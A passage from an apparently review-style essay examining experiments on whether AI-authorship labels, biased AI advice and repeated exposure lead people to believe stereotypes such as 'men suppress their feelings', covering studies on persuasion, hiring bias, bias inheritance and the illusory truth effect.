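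These intervals make the result much more informative than the one from the autocomplete study. At one end of the first interval, the AI label would have removed about 30 per cent of the argument's effect; at the other, it would have added 8 per cent. The standard deviation of the opinion changes was about 16 points, so the interval in *d* is roughly −0.18 to 0.05. This rules out a moderate effect in either direction for these arguments, but not a small penalty. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded readers who had not believed the label, the gap between the AI and the human expert widened to −1.82 points and came close to significance (p = 0.063). Older readers reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

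This finding may not fully carry over to prejudiced claims. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that the arguments could change minds, whereas most adults already have views about men and women. The messages were also full of evidence and cited experts, and readers who are given good reasons have less need to ask where they came from. A claim like "men suppress their feelings" usually comes without any reasons, and a label might matter more when readers have nothing else to go on.

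### Compared with whom

An experiment on bad arguments comes closer to prejudiced claims in this respect. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a logical fallacy. Each participant saw a single kind of label throughout: written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI assistance, by AI with human assistance, or no label. The comments did not vary with the label. Participants rated how logically accurate each comment was, from 1 to 5. For the fallacious comments, the averages were:

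| Label | Perceived logical accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Nahar and colleagues found that the human label raised ratings of badly argued comments by nearly a full point compared with no label, while the AI label barely changed them. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. Without the unlabelled comments for comparison, the 0.82-point gap between the human and AI labels might have looked like a penalty for AI. Readers who saw the labels "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they checked the reasoning less carefully.

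The human label may make such a difference because readers in 2026 no longer assume that a person wrote a comment under a news story. A reader who already suspects a machine learns more from a human label than from an AI one. Even in July 2024, when Gallegos and colleagues asked readers who had seen no label, 39 per cent thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

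The results are relevant to prejudice because participants were more lenient towards hasty generalisation than towards several of the other seven fallacies. Hasty generalisation means drawing a conclusion about a whole group from a few cases, as when somebody with two cold uncles concludes that men are cold. But the comments were about fairly neutral subjects, such as culture and digital rights. Participants had also received a short introduction to fallacies and were looking for faulty reasoning, which people scrolling through a chatbot's answer usually don't do.

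The effect of an AI label also depends on which human source it is compared with. The study of persuasion compared it with a strong rival, a policy expert, and the AI label did about as well, perhaps because the AI was also described as an expert. In health communication, the AI label often does worse. *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports in its literature review that readers tend to rate messages on vaccines, vaping and medical advice lower when they learn that AI produced them. For claims about social groups, there is no obvious expert equivalent to a doctor. The realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a relative or a stranger on a forum, and experiments with prejudiced sentences have not yet compared an AI label with either.

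### What readers notice and what experimenters ask

News researchers have tested machine bylines for two decades with contradictory results. Sundar and Nass found in 2001 that readers rated news higher in quality when they thought a computer had selected it. Later experiments on automated writing most often found no difference, though some favored the machine and others the human. A meta-analysis of 12 experiments found no difference in credibility. One reason may be that many readers never looked at the byline.

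Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, tested this with 820 Americans. They read a short news story about the weather or the stock market, credited to either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Half first saw a notice, for at least five seconds, saying who wrote the story. Afterwards, about 98 per cent of those who saw the notice could name the kind of author, compared with no more than 53 per cent of those who didn't.

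Across the whole sample, readers rated the story's credibility 5.24 out of 7 under the human byline and 5.04 under the algorithm's (*d* ≈ 0.15), and all of the difference came from those who had seen the notice. A null result from an experiment with an ordinary byline may therefore mean only that people overlooked the byline. That does not explain the null result of Gallegos and colleagues, whose readers knew who the author was and were still not influenced by it.

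The result also depends on which rating readers are asked to give. The credibility score in Waddell averages ratings of how accurate, authentic and believable the text seemed. The byline had no significant effect on "accurate" (5.03 for the algorithm, 5.13 for the human) or "believable" (5.44 and 5.52). The difference came from "authentic", where readers who had seen the notice gave the algorithm 4.40 and the human 5.19. The human also scored higher on "trustworthy". People may well consider a machine's text inauthentic, as they would a reproduction of a painting, without doubting what it says. For a prejudiced claim, the ratings that matter are accuracy and believability.

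Asking people to choose between texts is an even less direct way to measure what they believe. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), 846 people picked the better of two answers to popular questions such as "What started WWII?", one written by a person and one by an AI model. They mostly preferred the AI answers. Disclosing who wrote each answer weakened this preference but didn't eliminate it. Someone might choose the human's answer out of loyalty, or because they like a personal tone, and still believe both answers.

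Waddell also tested for the machine heuristic directly. Readers rated their agreement with two statements, that a story written by an algorithm must be objective and that it must be free of bias. The average was 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, so readers tended to disagree, and the byline did not significantly change their answers. Half of the stories included a political interpretation, such as that the heat was evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies had lifted the stock market. If people value machines for their neutrality, the algorithm byline should have helped most in these stories, but the interpretation did not significantly change the byline's effect (p = 0.88). This is evidence against the idea that an AI label makes a contentious claim about women or immigrants look impartial, though stories about temperatures and share prices are very different from such claims.

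### A label that helped false claims

The largest gain in credibility from an AI label comes from a study in China. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people eight posts on food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo. ChatGPT wrote all eight, basing four on a fact-checking site's corrections and four on the rumours they corrected. Randomly selected posts carried a red line at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

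The label lowered the credibility of the correct posts by 0.21 points and raised that of the false ones by 0.71. Without it, readers rated the correct posts 0.84 points higher than the false ones. With it, their ratings of the two no longer differed significantly, and the false posts were 0.09 points ahead. The label raised the credibility of false posts on food safety less among readers with a negative attitude to AI, but even they rated the labelled ones about 0.7 points higher than the unlabelled ones.

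Lin and Zhang attribute the gain to the machine heuristic, which makes a factual-sounding falsehood seem objective, and the loss to a feeling that a machine lacks the warmth and accountability of a good explainer. They add that Chinese readers may be more optimistic about AI than Western ones, but their experiment could not test this because it had no Western readers. A simpler explanation is that a red notice that something has been "detected" may have left people unsure what to think. Unsure people tend to answer near the middle of the scale, which would pull low ratings up and high ratings down. The false posts also had more room to rise, because the researchers had picked rumours that an earlier group of readers found hard to believe.

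On either reading, the result matters for prejudice, because a label that raises belief only in false claims makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones. None of the other experiments found this. In Nahar and colleagues, the AI label barely helped bad arguments compared with no label. The autocomplete study, if anything, suggests the opposite, since agreement changed only for the accurate statements. The Chinese experiment is one strong result from eight posts about health, which is a reason to repeat it with claims about social groups but not to expect the same effect until someone does.

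### Why the results disagree

The results are easier to reconcile when the comparison in each experiment is in view:

| Study | Fixed content | AI label compared with | Result for the AI label | About social groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrano and colleagues | Biased statements | No notice | No change detected | Yes |
| *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* | Pictures | An artist | No change detected | Yes |
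| Bigman and colleagues | Story of a credit decision | An employee | Stereotype slightly stronger, not quite significant | Yes, through a decision |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | A policy expert, or no label | No change detected | No |
| Nahar and colleagues | Fallacious comments | A human, or no label | Below human, close to no label | No |
| Waddell | Weather and finance news | A reporter | Slightly less credible if noticed | No |
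| Lin and Zhang | Health posts | No label | False posts up, correct posts down | No |

Much of the supposed distrust of AI appears when AI-labeled text is compared with text that explicitly names a human author. Compared with no label, the AI label had almost no effect on policy arguments or fallacious comments, though the health posts were an exception. Topic probably explains some of the remaining variation in results, because people seem to want a responsible person behind medical advice and care less about who reports the temperature.

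The label's effect may also depend on the format of the text. *Equally Credible?* (Ptaszek and Metzger, 2026) found that people judged news articles about equally credible whether they were labelled as written by an AI or a human, but judged social media posts slightly more credible when the label named a human. Posts normally express a person's own views, so an AI author may seem out of place there. Attitudes to AI made no difference in this experiment, although they had mattered for the health posts in China.

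The best current estimate is that labeling a claim such as "men suppress their feelings" as AI-generated changes belief in it little, compared with showing no label. The evidence for this is thin in the most relevant cases, and good evidence comes only from less relevant ones. It also doesn't rule out that the label makes some readers believe the claim more and others less, so that the effects cancel out in the average.

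### Labels as a transparency measure

The European Union's AI Act and Chinese regulations require labels on AI-generated content, and members of the US Congress introduced two bills with similar aims in 2023. One hope behind such rules is that people will read text more critically if they know a machine wrote it.

Most of these proposals would leave human writing unlabeled, so the comparison that matters for policy, as Gallegos and colleagues point out, is between an AI label and no label. In their experiment, the two differed by 0.11 points out of 100. They conclude that labels may be worth having because people are entitled to know where a text came from, but that lawmakers should not count on them to make AI-generated arguments less persuasive. The same probably goes for AI-generated stereotypes. A label identifies the source of a claim but gives no information about whether the claim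 is true, so a reader who already half believes that men suppress their feelings has no new reason to doubt it.

Compulsory labels could also change how readers interpret unlabelled texts. If readers came to expect a label on everything a machine writes, they would assume a person wrote any unlabelled text. In Nahar and colleagues, the human label was the one that made bad arguments more acceptable. Someone who wanted to spread a slander about a minority would then gain more by removing the AI label, or by adding a line saying a person wrote the text, than by invoking a machine's authority.

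## How people take over the bias of a machine that advises them

Labeling a claim such as "men suppress their feelings" as AI-generated seems to have little effect on how much people believe it. But a machine can also pass on a stereotype without stating it. For example, a program that scores job applicants may rate every man as less open about his feelings than an equally open woman.

Following such advice is different from accepting the general claim. A recruiter may lower her opinion of Daniel because she assumes that the program found something in his file, without having any view about men in general. Another recruiter may believe that men suppress their feelings but overrule the program about Daniel because she has met him. Experiments on advice can show how a machine's bias harms the people it rates even if nobody believes the stereotype. Some also test whether people who have received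 biased advice for a while start to make the same biased judgements on their own, which comes closer to measuring belief.

### Weight of advice

The weight of advice, which Logg and colleagues used for guesses about a person's weight, works equally well for a judgement of character. Suppose the recruiter reads Daniel's application and rates his openness at 60 out of 100. The program gives him 30, and she settles on 48. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that she moved:

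(48 − 60) / (30 − 60) = 0.4

If a person gives a program's advice a weight of 0.4, and the program rates every man 30 points lower than she would but agrees with her about women, her ratings of men fall by 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. The bias she takes over is the program's bias multiplied by the weight she gives its advice.

People usually give advice less weight than their own opinion. Bailey, Leon and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022). On average, people moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37 per cent when the description was neutral, and 48 per cent when it suggested the advice was good. If people gave the invented program those weights, Daniel would lose about 10, 11 and 14 points respectively, so a bad reputation would make the program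 only slightly less harmful to him.

When the description was neutral, people also shifted their answers more on subjective or uncertain questions than on questions with a definite answer. Judgements of character are subjective. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* applies the measure to both kinds of question. Participants estimated the age and trustworthiness of the same 24 faces, saw advice from an unnamed source, and revised their estimates.

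The weight can also serve as a rough measure of trust. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if a person combines two estimates according to how precise she thinks each one is, a weight of *w* means she treats the advice as *w* / (1 − *w*) times as precise as her own estimate. By this formula, Logg and colleagues' participants treated the algorithm's advice as 0.82 times as precise as their own estimates, and other people's advice as 0.43 times as precise.

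The weight of advice becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the program had given Daniel 59 and the recruiter had moved from 60 to 62, her weight of advice would be −2. An average can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who ignores the advice 70 per cent of the time and copies it 30 per cent of the time has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. Most of the study's 89 participants, who judged the proportions of coloured dots with a machine's help, did compromise. For questions with only two possible answers, researchers instead count how often people switch from their own answer to the adviser's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction.

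### First impressions of strangers

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested whether a machine's advice strengthens people's stereotypes. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of young White men and women and chose the traits that fitted their first impression of each person. In the first two experiments, participants picked two of six traits for each face. Earlier raters had associated two of the six with men, two with women and two with neither.

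After judging 24 faces and taking a short rest, participants judged 24 new faces with two of the six traits highlighted. The researchers said that an AI had recommended these traits after analysing the face, but they had chosen the traits themselves in advance. In one group, the highlighted traits always matched the stereotype of the person's sex, and in another they always contradicted it.

Each trait had a score from 1 (strongly associated with women) to 5 (strongly associated with men). A participant's bias was the average score of the traits chosen for men minus the average for women. Before any advice, every group was biased in the stereotypical direction. Stereotypical advice increased this bias, while counter-stereotypical advice reversed it, so that people chose more masculine traits for women than for men. In experiment 2, which had 191 participants, the difference between the two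 groups after the advice was very large (*d* = 2.59).

Allan and colleagues also calculated how much of the bias in the advice reached people's choices. If the recommended traits scored 2 points higher for men than for women, and a participant's chosen traits scored 1 point higher, the share was 50 per cent. In experiment 1 the share was 37 per cent for stereotypical advice and 21 per cent for counter-stereotypical advice. In experiment 2 it was 46 and 29 per cent (*d* = 0.63). Experiment 1 also included weaker advice, in which only one of the two highlighted traits was gendered. The shares for this advice were almost the same (38 and 21 per cent), so people took over bias roughly in proportion to what the advice contained.

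The researchers conclude that advice spreads more easily when it reinforces a stereotype. The shares of 46 and 29 per cent support this less well than it seems, because they include the bias that people already had. Suppose the available bias was 2 points and participants began with a stereotypical bias of 0.2. Those with stereotypical advice would end at 0.92 (46 per cent of 2), having moved 0.72 points. Those with counter-stereotypical advice would end at −0.58 (29 per cent of 2 in the other direction), having moved 0.78 points, which is slightly more. Counter-stereotypical advice changes people more whenever the initial bias is over 8.5 per cent of the available bias. Stereotypical advice does leave people with more bias, but partly because they already had some in that direction.

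Participants agreed with advice about women equally often whether or not it fitted the stereotype, but they agreed less with advice that gave men feminine traits. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of work for equality have challenged stereotypes of women but not those of men. If so, the belief that men suppress their feelings might be harder for a machine to change than a comparable belief about women. However, some of the agreement about men may come from people choosing masculine traits they would have chosen without the advice.

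### When a language model writes the advice

Experiments 3 and 4 replaced the highlighted words with descriptions of about 30 words written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers gave the model three traits and prompted it to describe a person's character without mentioning sex or appearance. They gave it no faces, so the descriptions elaborated on the traits without adding any evidence. Participants now chose three traits from nine.

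The gap between the two kinds of advice narrowed:

| Experiment | Form of the advice | Share of stereotypical bias taken up | Share of counter-stereotypical bias taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highlighted traits | 37% | 21% |
| 2 | Highlighted traits | 46% | 29% |
| 3 | Description that had to use the exact traits | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | Freer description | 51% | 40% |

In experiments 3 and 4, the difference between the columns was no longer significant (*d* = 0.20 and 0.30). The descriptions mainly raised the share for counter-stereotypical advice, which was significantly higher in experiment 3 than in experiment 2 (*d* = 0.46). The share for stereotypical advice was not significantly higher. A few fluent sentences may make an unexpected judgement easier to accept, while people may accept an expected one without them. But participants were not randomly assigned to the experiments. Those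 in experiment 2 came from a different recruitment panel and were about 52 years old on average, compared with a little under 40 in experiment 3, so the text may not be the only cause.

Some participants in these two experiments received descriptions built from neutral traits. In experiment 3, this removed any detectable bias from their choices. In experiment 4, where the model could word the descriptions more freely, participants chose the neutral traits less often and a significant bias remained. Unbiased advice therefore reduces bias only if people find it convincing enough to follow.

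None of the four experiments isolates the effect of the machine's authority, because the researchers told every participant that the adviser was an AI. No group received advice from a person, and no group saw highlighted words without an explanation. A highlighted word attracts attention whoever highlighted it, and people who have no idea what a stranger is like may welcome any suggestion. The experiments show that people take over bias from an adviser they believe to be a machine, but they might have taken over just as much from a psychologist or another participant.

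### Separating the label from the advice

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, varied who participants were told was advising them. Their first experiment used a task that didn't involve social groups. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants judged 53 per cent of the sets to be more sad.

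The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these answers. It exaggerated their slight bias towards sad and called 65 per cent of new sets sad. Another 50 people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets themselves. They called 55 per cent sad, which was not significantly more than the first group had.

Four further groups of 50 then did the task with an adviser. In each of 300 rounds, they gave their own answer, saw the adviser's answer, and could switch. The advice came from the network or from the people who had studied the earlier answers. Independently of this, the researchers said that it came from an AI or from another participant. Because each participant answered before seeing the advice for that set, the experiment also showed whether people's own first answers became sadder over time:

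| Stated adviser | Actual adviser | Switched when the adviser disagreed | Increase in "sad" first answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Human | AI | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| AI | Humans | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Humans | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

Averaged over the two actual advisers, the AI label raised switching by about 18 percentage points, or roughly *d* = 1.2. This effect was far larger than that of the byline in Waddell's news experiment. Switching rose by only about 3 points when the advice really came from the network.

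The content of the advice had a larger effect than the label on first answers, the reverse of the result for switching. Advice from the network shifted first answers about 3.5 points further toward "sad" than advice from people did, a significant difference. The AI label added about 2.1 points, which was not significant on average, although its effect grew significantly over the rounds. The evidence that content mattered more for first answers is therefore weaker than the evidence that the label dominated switching.

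The two measures probably differ because they depend on different information. When an adviser disagrees about one set of faces, a participant sees only the word "sad" or "happy", which looks the same whoever gave it. She doesn't find out who was right, so the adviser's label is her best guide to whether to switch. Learning a bias takes many rounds of biased advice. The network's answers leaned towards "sad" by about 15 points and the human advisers' by about 5. Even someone who completely trusts an almost unbiased adviser will not learn much bias from it.

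The rule from the weight-of-advice example, lean times weight, fits the results quite well. Multiplying the adviser's lean by the rate of switching gives 5.0, 2.6, 1.5 and 0.5 points for the four rows of the table. The actual increases are in the same order and between 1.3 and 1.6 times as large. This rough calculation from four averages does not prove the rule, but it explains why the content of the advice had a larger effect than the AI label. The label made people about 2.3 times as likely to switch, while the network's lean was about 3.2 times that of the human advisers. Glickman and Sharot add that a network's answers are more consistent than people's, which makes any pattern in them easier to pick up.

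This is the clearest evidence in this area that people defer to something because they think it is a machine. They had little reason to defer to the network so much more than to a person, since it was right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the people whose answers had trained it. However, the researchers described the AI more favourably, as "trained to perform the task", and the human only as another participant who had already done it. A human described as an expert in facial expressions might have been as persuasive.

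It is uncertain how far the result applies to prejudice. People expect computers to be good at tasks like judging a crowd of faces in half a second, which also has a correct answer. Neither is true of judging whether a man is hiding his feelings. A study that combined the two designs could settle the matter. It would use the first-impressions task of Allan and colleagues, and tell some participants that the recommended traits came from an AI and others that the same traits came from a person.

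### Bias that remains in people's own judgements

In their second experiment, Glickman and Sharot tested how different kinds of machine advice change people's judgement. Each of 120 participants watched moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They worked in turn with three algorithms, all presented as AI. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 points too high, and one made large random errors.

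Participants decided how much weight the algorithm's answer should get before they saw it. For example, a person who had estimated 53 per cent might give the algorithm a weight of 0.6. If the algorithm's answer was 73 per cent, the joint answer was 0.4 × 53 + 0.6 × 73 = 65 per cent. Because participants could not check whether the algorithm's answer looked plausible, they had to rely on their general opinion of the algorithm.

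With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates became about 2 points higher than before (*d* = 0.28). In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials. Their bias reached about 5 points (*d* = 0.72) and grew with practice. The correct algorithm made people more accurate. People can therefore learn a machine's errors as well as its knowledge, even when they don't copy its answers.

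Participants also said that the correct algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. A recruiter who thinks she is ignoring a biased program may still be influenced by it.

In those experiments, the algorithm was still giving advice while people's judgements drifted. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) also tested people after the advice stopped. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and diagnosed an invented disease. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, or the reverse for some participants. The rule was easy, and people who never received advice rarely made mistakes.

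A supposed AI helped some participants by labelling each sample positive or negative. It was right about 50 of the 60 samples, but always wrong about one type, in which the colours were divided 40 to 60. This pattern resembles prejudice more than random error does. A recruitment program could be right about nearly everybody and consistently wrong about one group, and its good record with the others would give users a reason to trust it.

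In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who used the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. In the second, 199 people judged samples either with the AI or alone, and then all of them judged another 25 without help. In this later round, people who had used the AI still misclassified 18 per cent of the critical samples, down from 35 per cent while they were using it. People who had never used it misclassified 5 per cent.

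In the third experiment, half of the 197 participants worked with the AI first and then alone, and the other half did the reverse. Those who began with the AI got 37 per cent of the critical samples wrong with it and 33 per cent wrong without it, which was not a significant improvement. Those who began alone got 7 per cent wrong, then 37 per cent once they had the AI, so practising the correct rule first did not visibly protect them.

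Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who have stopped looking carefully may need time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The AI had never labelled samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, and the instructions gave no answer for them. Former users still classified these samples in the direction of the AI's error more often than other participants did (2.9 against 2.2 times out of five in the second experiment, and 3.7 against 2.7 in the third). This suggests that they had learned a general rule, since inattention alone should not shift answers on ambiguous samples in a particular direction.

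Noticing errors was not enough to stop people from taking over the AI's bias. In the second experiment, 58 per cent of the people who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes in its advice, as did 81 per cent of participants in the third. But people worked without the AI immediately after working with it, so the experiments do not show whether the errors last for days or weeks. The experiments also did not compare the AI with a human adviser, and people might have learned the same errors from a respected doctor.

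Biased advice about individuals could lead to something like a general belief. A recruiter who has seen hundreds of low scores for men might start to expect coldness from them, without ever reading that "men suppress their feelings". But the experiments with moving dots and tissue samples don't involve social groups, about which people already have opinions that they might be ashamed to express. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with AI-generated pictures of financial managers does, although it tests exposure rather than advice.

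### Racially biased hiring recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied advice about people of different races in a simulated hiring task. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five applicants to interview. Four applicants were equally qualified. Two of these were White men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, with names and memberships that indicated their race. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Choosing three qualified applicants therefore always meant choosing more from one group than the other.

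Participants first chose without any advice. They then received recommendations, supposedly from an AI, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates, or reversed them. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates of one group and neither of the other. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more White candidates:

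| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favoured White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

For high-status jobs, such as sales engineer, the moderately biased AI favoured White candidates in 74 per cent of cases, and participants favoured them at almost exactly the same rate. The differences between severely biased advice and neutral or no advice were all significant, but some of those for moderately biased advice were not. The analysis used 1,526 of 2,300 trials. The researchers removed 345 because the participant had chosen the unqualified applicant, and 429 because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first participants.

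People followed the advice whichever group it favoured, so the AI was not simply confirming their prejudices. Their stated beliefs about race and status did not help predict their choices either. Participants could discriminate against Black applicants because the AI did, whatever they thought about Black people, which supports the distinction between following advice and believing a claim.

The figure of 90 per cent still overstates how much weight people gave the AI. When four candidates are equally good, even slight reliance on a recommendation could break the tie. Accepting both recommended candidates also guaranteed their group the majority. Measuring how strongly people relied on the AI would require making the recommended candidates worse and seeing when participants stopped choosing them. However, real recruiters often face applicants of similar quality, so even a weak influence could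 lose someone an interview.

Scepticism about the AI gave people limited protection from its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 per cent less likely to prefer White candidates for high-status jobs when it severely favoured non-White candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 per cent on average when severe bias followed the familiar stereotype, but by 49 per cent when the bias went against the stereotype. They may have recognised only the kind of bias they expected. That comparison was exploratory, but it fits an earlier study that Wilson and colleagues cite. In that study of German and Turkish applicants, by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

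University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) states that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect social groups with certain ideas. In the paper, the order of the test and the hiring task interacted significantly with the status of the job, but no comparison between individual conditions was significant. The widely reported 13 per cent is therefore a trend in the estimates, and a new experiment would have to confirm it before employers could rely on it.

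Like the first-impressions study, the hiring experiment had no human adviser. It shows that people act on biased advice from an AI, but not that they would have resisted the same advice from a colleague.

### Advice that people do not follow

People do not always follow a machine's advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with either a language model or another person. Both kinds of adviser suggested nearly the same amount on average (£36.70 and £35.90). The model gave more facts and justified its recommendations more often, and participants preferred its advice. Yet donations did not differ between the two groups, or from those of people who had received no advice. Only 64 per cent of those with a human adviser believed that they had talked to a human, but restricting the analysis to them did not change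 this result. Perhaps people see how much to give as a personal decision on which no adviser is an authority.

People may be more careful about following a machine's advice in court, where a decision affects someone's freedom. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also describes several studies of real decisions in which officials often overrode the recommendations. Frequent overriding limits how much bias a machine can pass on, but it does not make the decisions fair. In a study of sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that race helped to predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, and that Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences.

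## Whether repeated exposure breeds belief

People usually encounter a stereotype more than once. A reader who asks a chatbot about dating, fatherhood and office politics may be told each time that men suppress their feelings, after hearing the same from relatives for years. The second and third answers may give her no new evidence, but repetition can still make the claim seem truer to her (the truth effect), whatever she thinks of the speaker. If people who use chatbots come to believe more prejudiced claims, the cause may therefore be repetition rather than the perceived authority of machines.

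### From repetition to belief

In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate the validity of plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). They repeated the exercise two and four weeks later, with half of the statements old and half new. Hassan and Barber (2021) write in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that ratings of the old statements rose with each session, whether or not the statements were true. The list also contained claims about whole societies, and *That's just like, your opinion, man* gives the false example "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies".

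Many experiments have since found the same pattern. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the average effect at 0.37, on a scale nearly the same as *d*. This estimate allows for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The correction was needed because an earlier review had found significant results in 96 per cent of studies, which suggests that many non-significant results went unpublished. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements such as trivia (0.41), perhaps because people read headlines more warily.

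The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process a statement. The argument, which *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* sets out, has four steps:

1. People process a sentence faster and more easily when they have read it before.
2. They notice this ease, but usually not what caused it.
3. Ease is often a good sign of truth, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one.
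4. They therefore take the ease as a sign that the sentence is true, even when it comes only from repetition.

Other sources of ease have the same effect, as this explanation predicts. Statements in a colour that is easy to read seem truer than statements in a faint one, even without repetition. The effect also reversed in an experiment that taught people to associate ease with falsehood. *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* reports that telling people a statement has appeared before has a smaller effect than repeating it, so experiencing the repetition seems to matter as well as knowing about it.

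A related theory, by Unkelbach and Rom, explains why repetition makes a sentence easier to process. Reading "men suppress their feelings" activates the ideas of men, suppression and feelings together and strengthens the links between them in memory, so the sentence seems more coherent the next time. Under both theories, repetition can make the sentence more believable without teaching the reader anything about men.

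### What each further repetition adds

Hassan and Barber wanted to know whether belief keeps growing. They showed people obscure but true trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked how interesting each item was. Some items appeared once and others up to 9 times, or up to 27 times in a second experiment. A week later, the participants (51 in the first experiment and 57 in the second) rated the truth of these items and of new ones from 1 to 6:

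| Earlier showings | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The second showing of a statement produced the largest gain. In the second experiment it added 0.62 points, half of the total gain from 27 showings. Hassan and Barber call the curve logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the number of showings adds the same amount. An exactly logarithmic curve with the same total gain would rise about a quarter of a point per doubling (1.23 points over 4.8 doublings). The actual curve was steeper than that at the start and almost flat after nine showings, where the remaining differences were not significant. A newly invented slander should therefore gain the most belief the first time somebody repeats it.

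Repetition can also backfire when people see it as an attempt to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview repeated up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. The researchers' model suggested that repetition made the claim more believable, but also made readers suspect persuasion and trust the founder less. A chatbot that makes the same remark about men in separate conversations on different subjects might not arouse this suspicion.

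### Whether knowledge or implausibility protects

Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what people knew, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Researchers had long assumed that repetition matters only when people have no idea whether a statement is true. Fazio and colleagues proposed that fluency, the ease of processing a statement, can override knowledge. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has since reopened that question. Firm opinions may not protect people either, since the study of climate-sceptical claims found that repetition raised belief even among people who accept climate science.

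The evidence on absurd statements is mixed. Ye and colleagues note that repetition did not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements, while Hassan and Barber cite an increase even for "The earth is a perfect square". Both results could be right, because a change in belief may not show up in true-or-false answers. Suppose people's belief in a statement follows a bell curve and repetition shifts everybody by 0.37 standard deviations. The share who call the statement true would rise from 50 to 64 per cent if half believed it before, but only from 2 to about 5 per cent if almost nobody did. An ordinary experiment could easily miss the smaller increase.

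Many stereotypes are in the middle of the scale, where the effect of repetition should be easiest to see. For example, the biased autocomplete statements that Serrano and colleagues tested had a neutral median rating. Repetition might make a more extreme slander more plausible by just as much, yet change hardly anyone's answer until people had heard it often enough to consider believing it.

### Experiments with stereotypes

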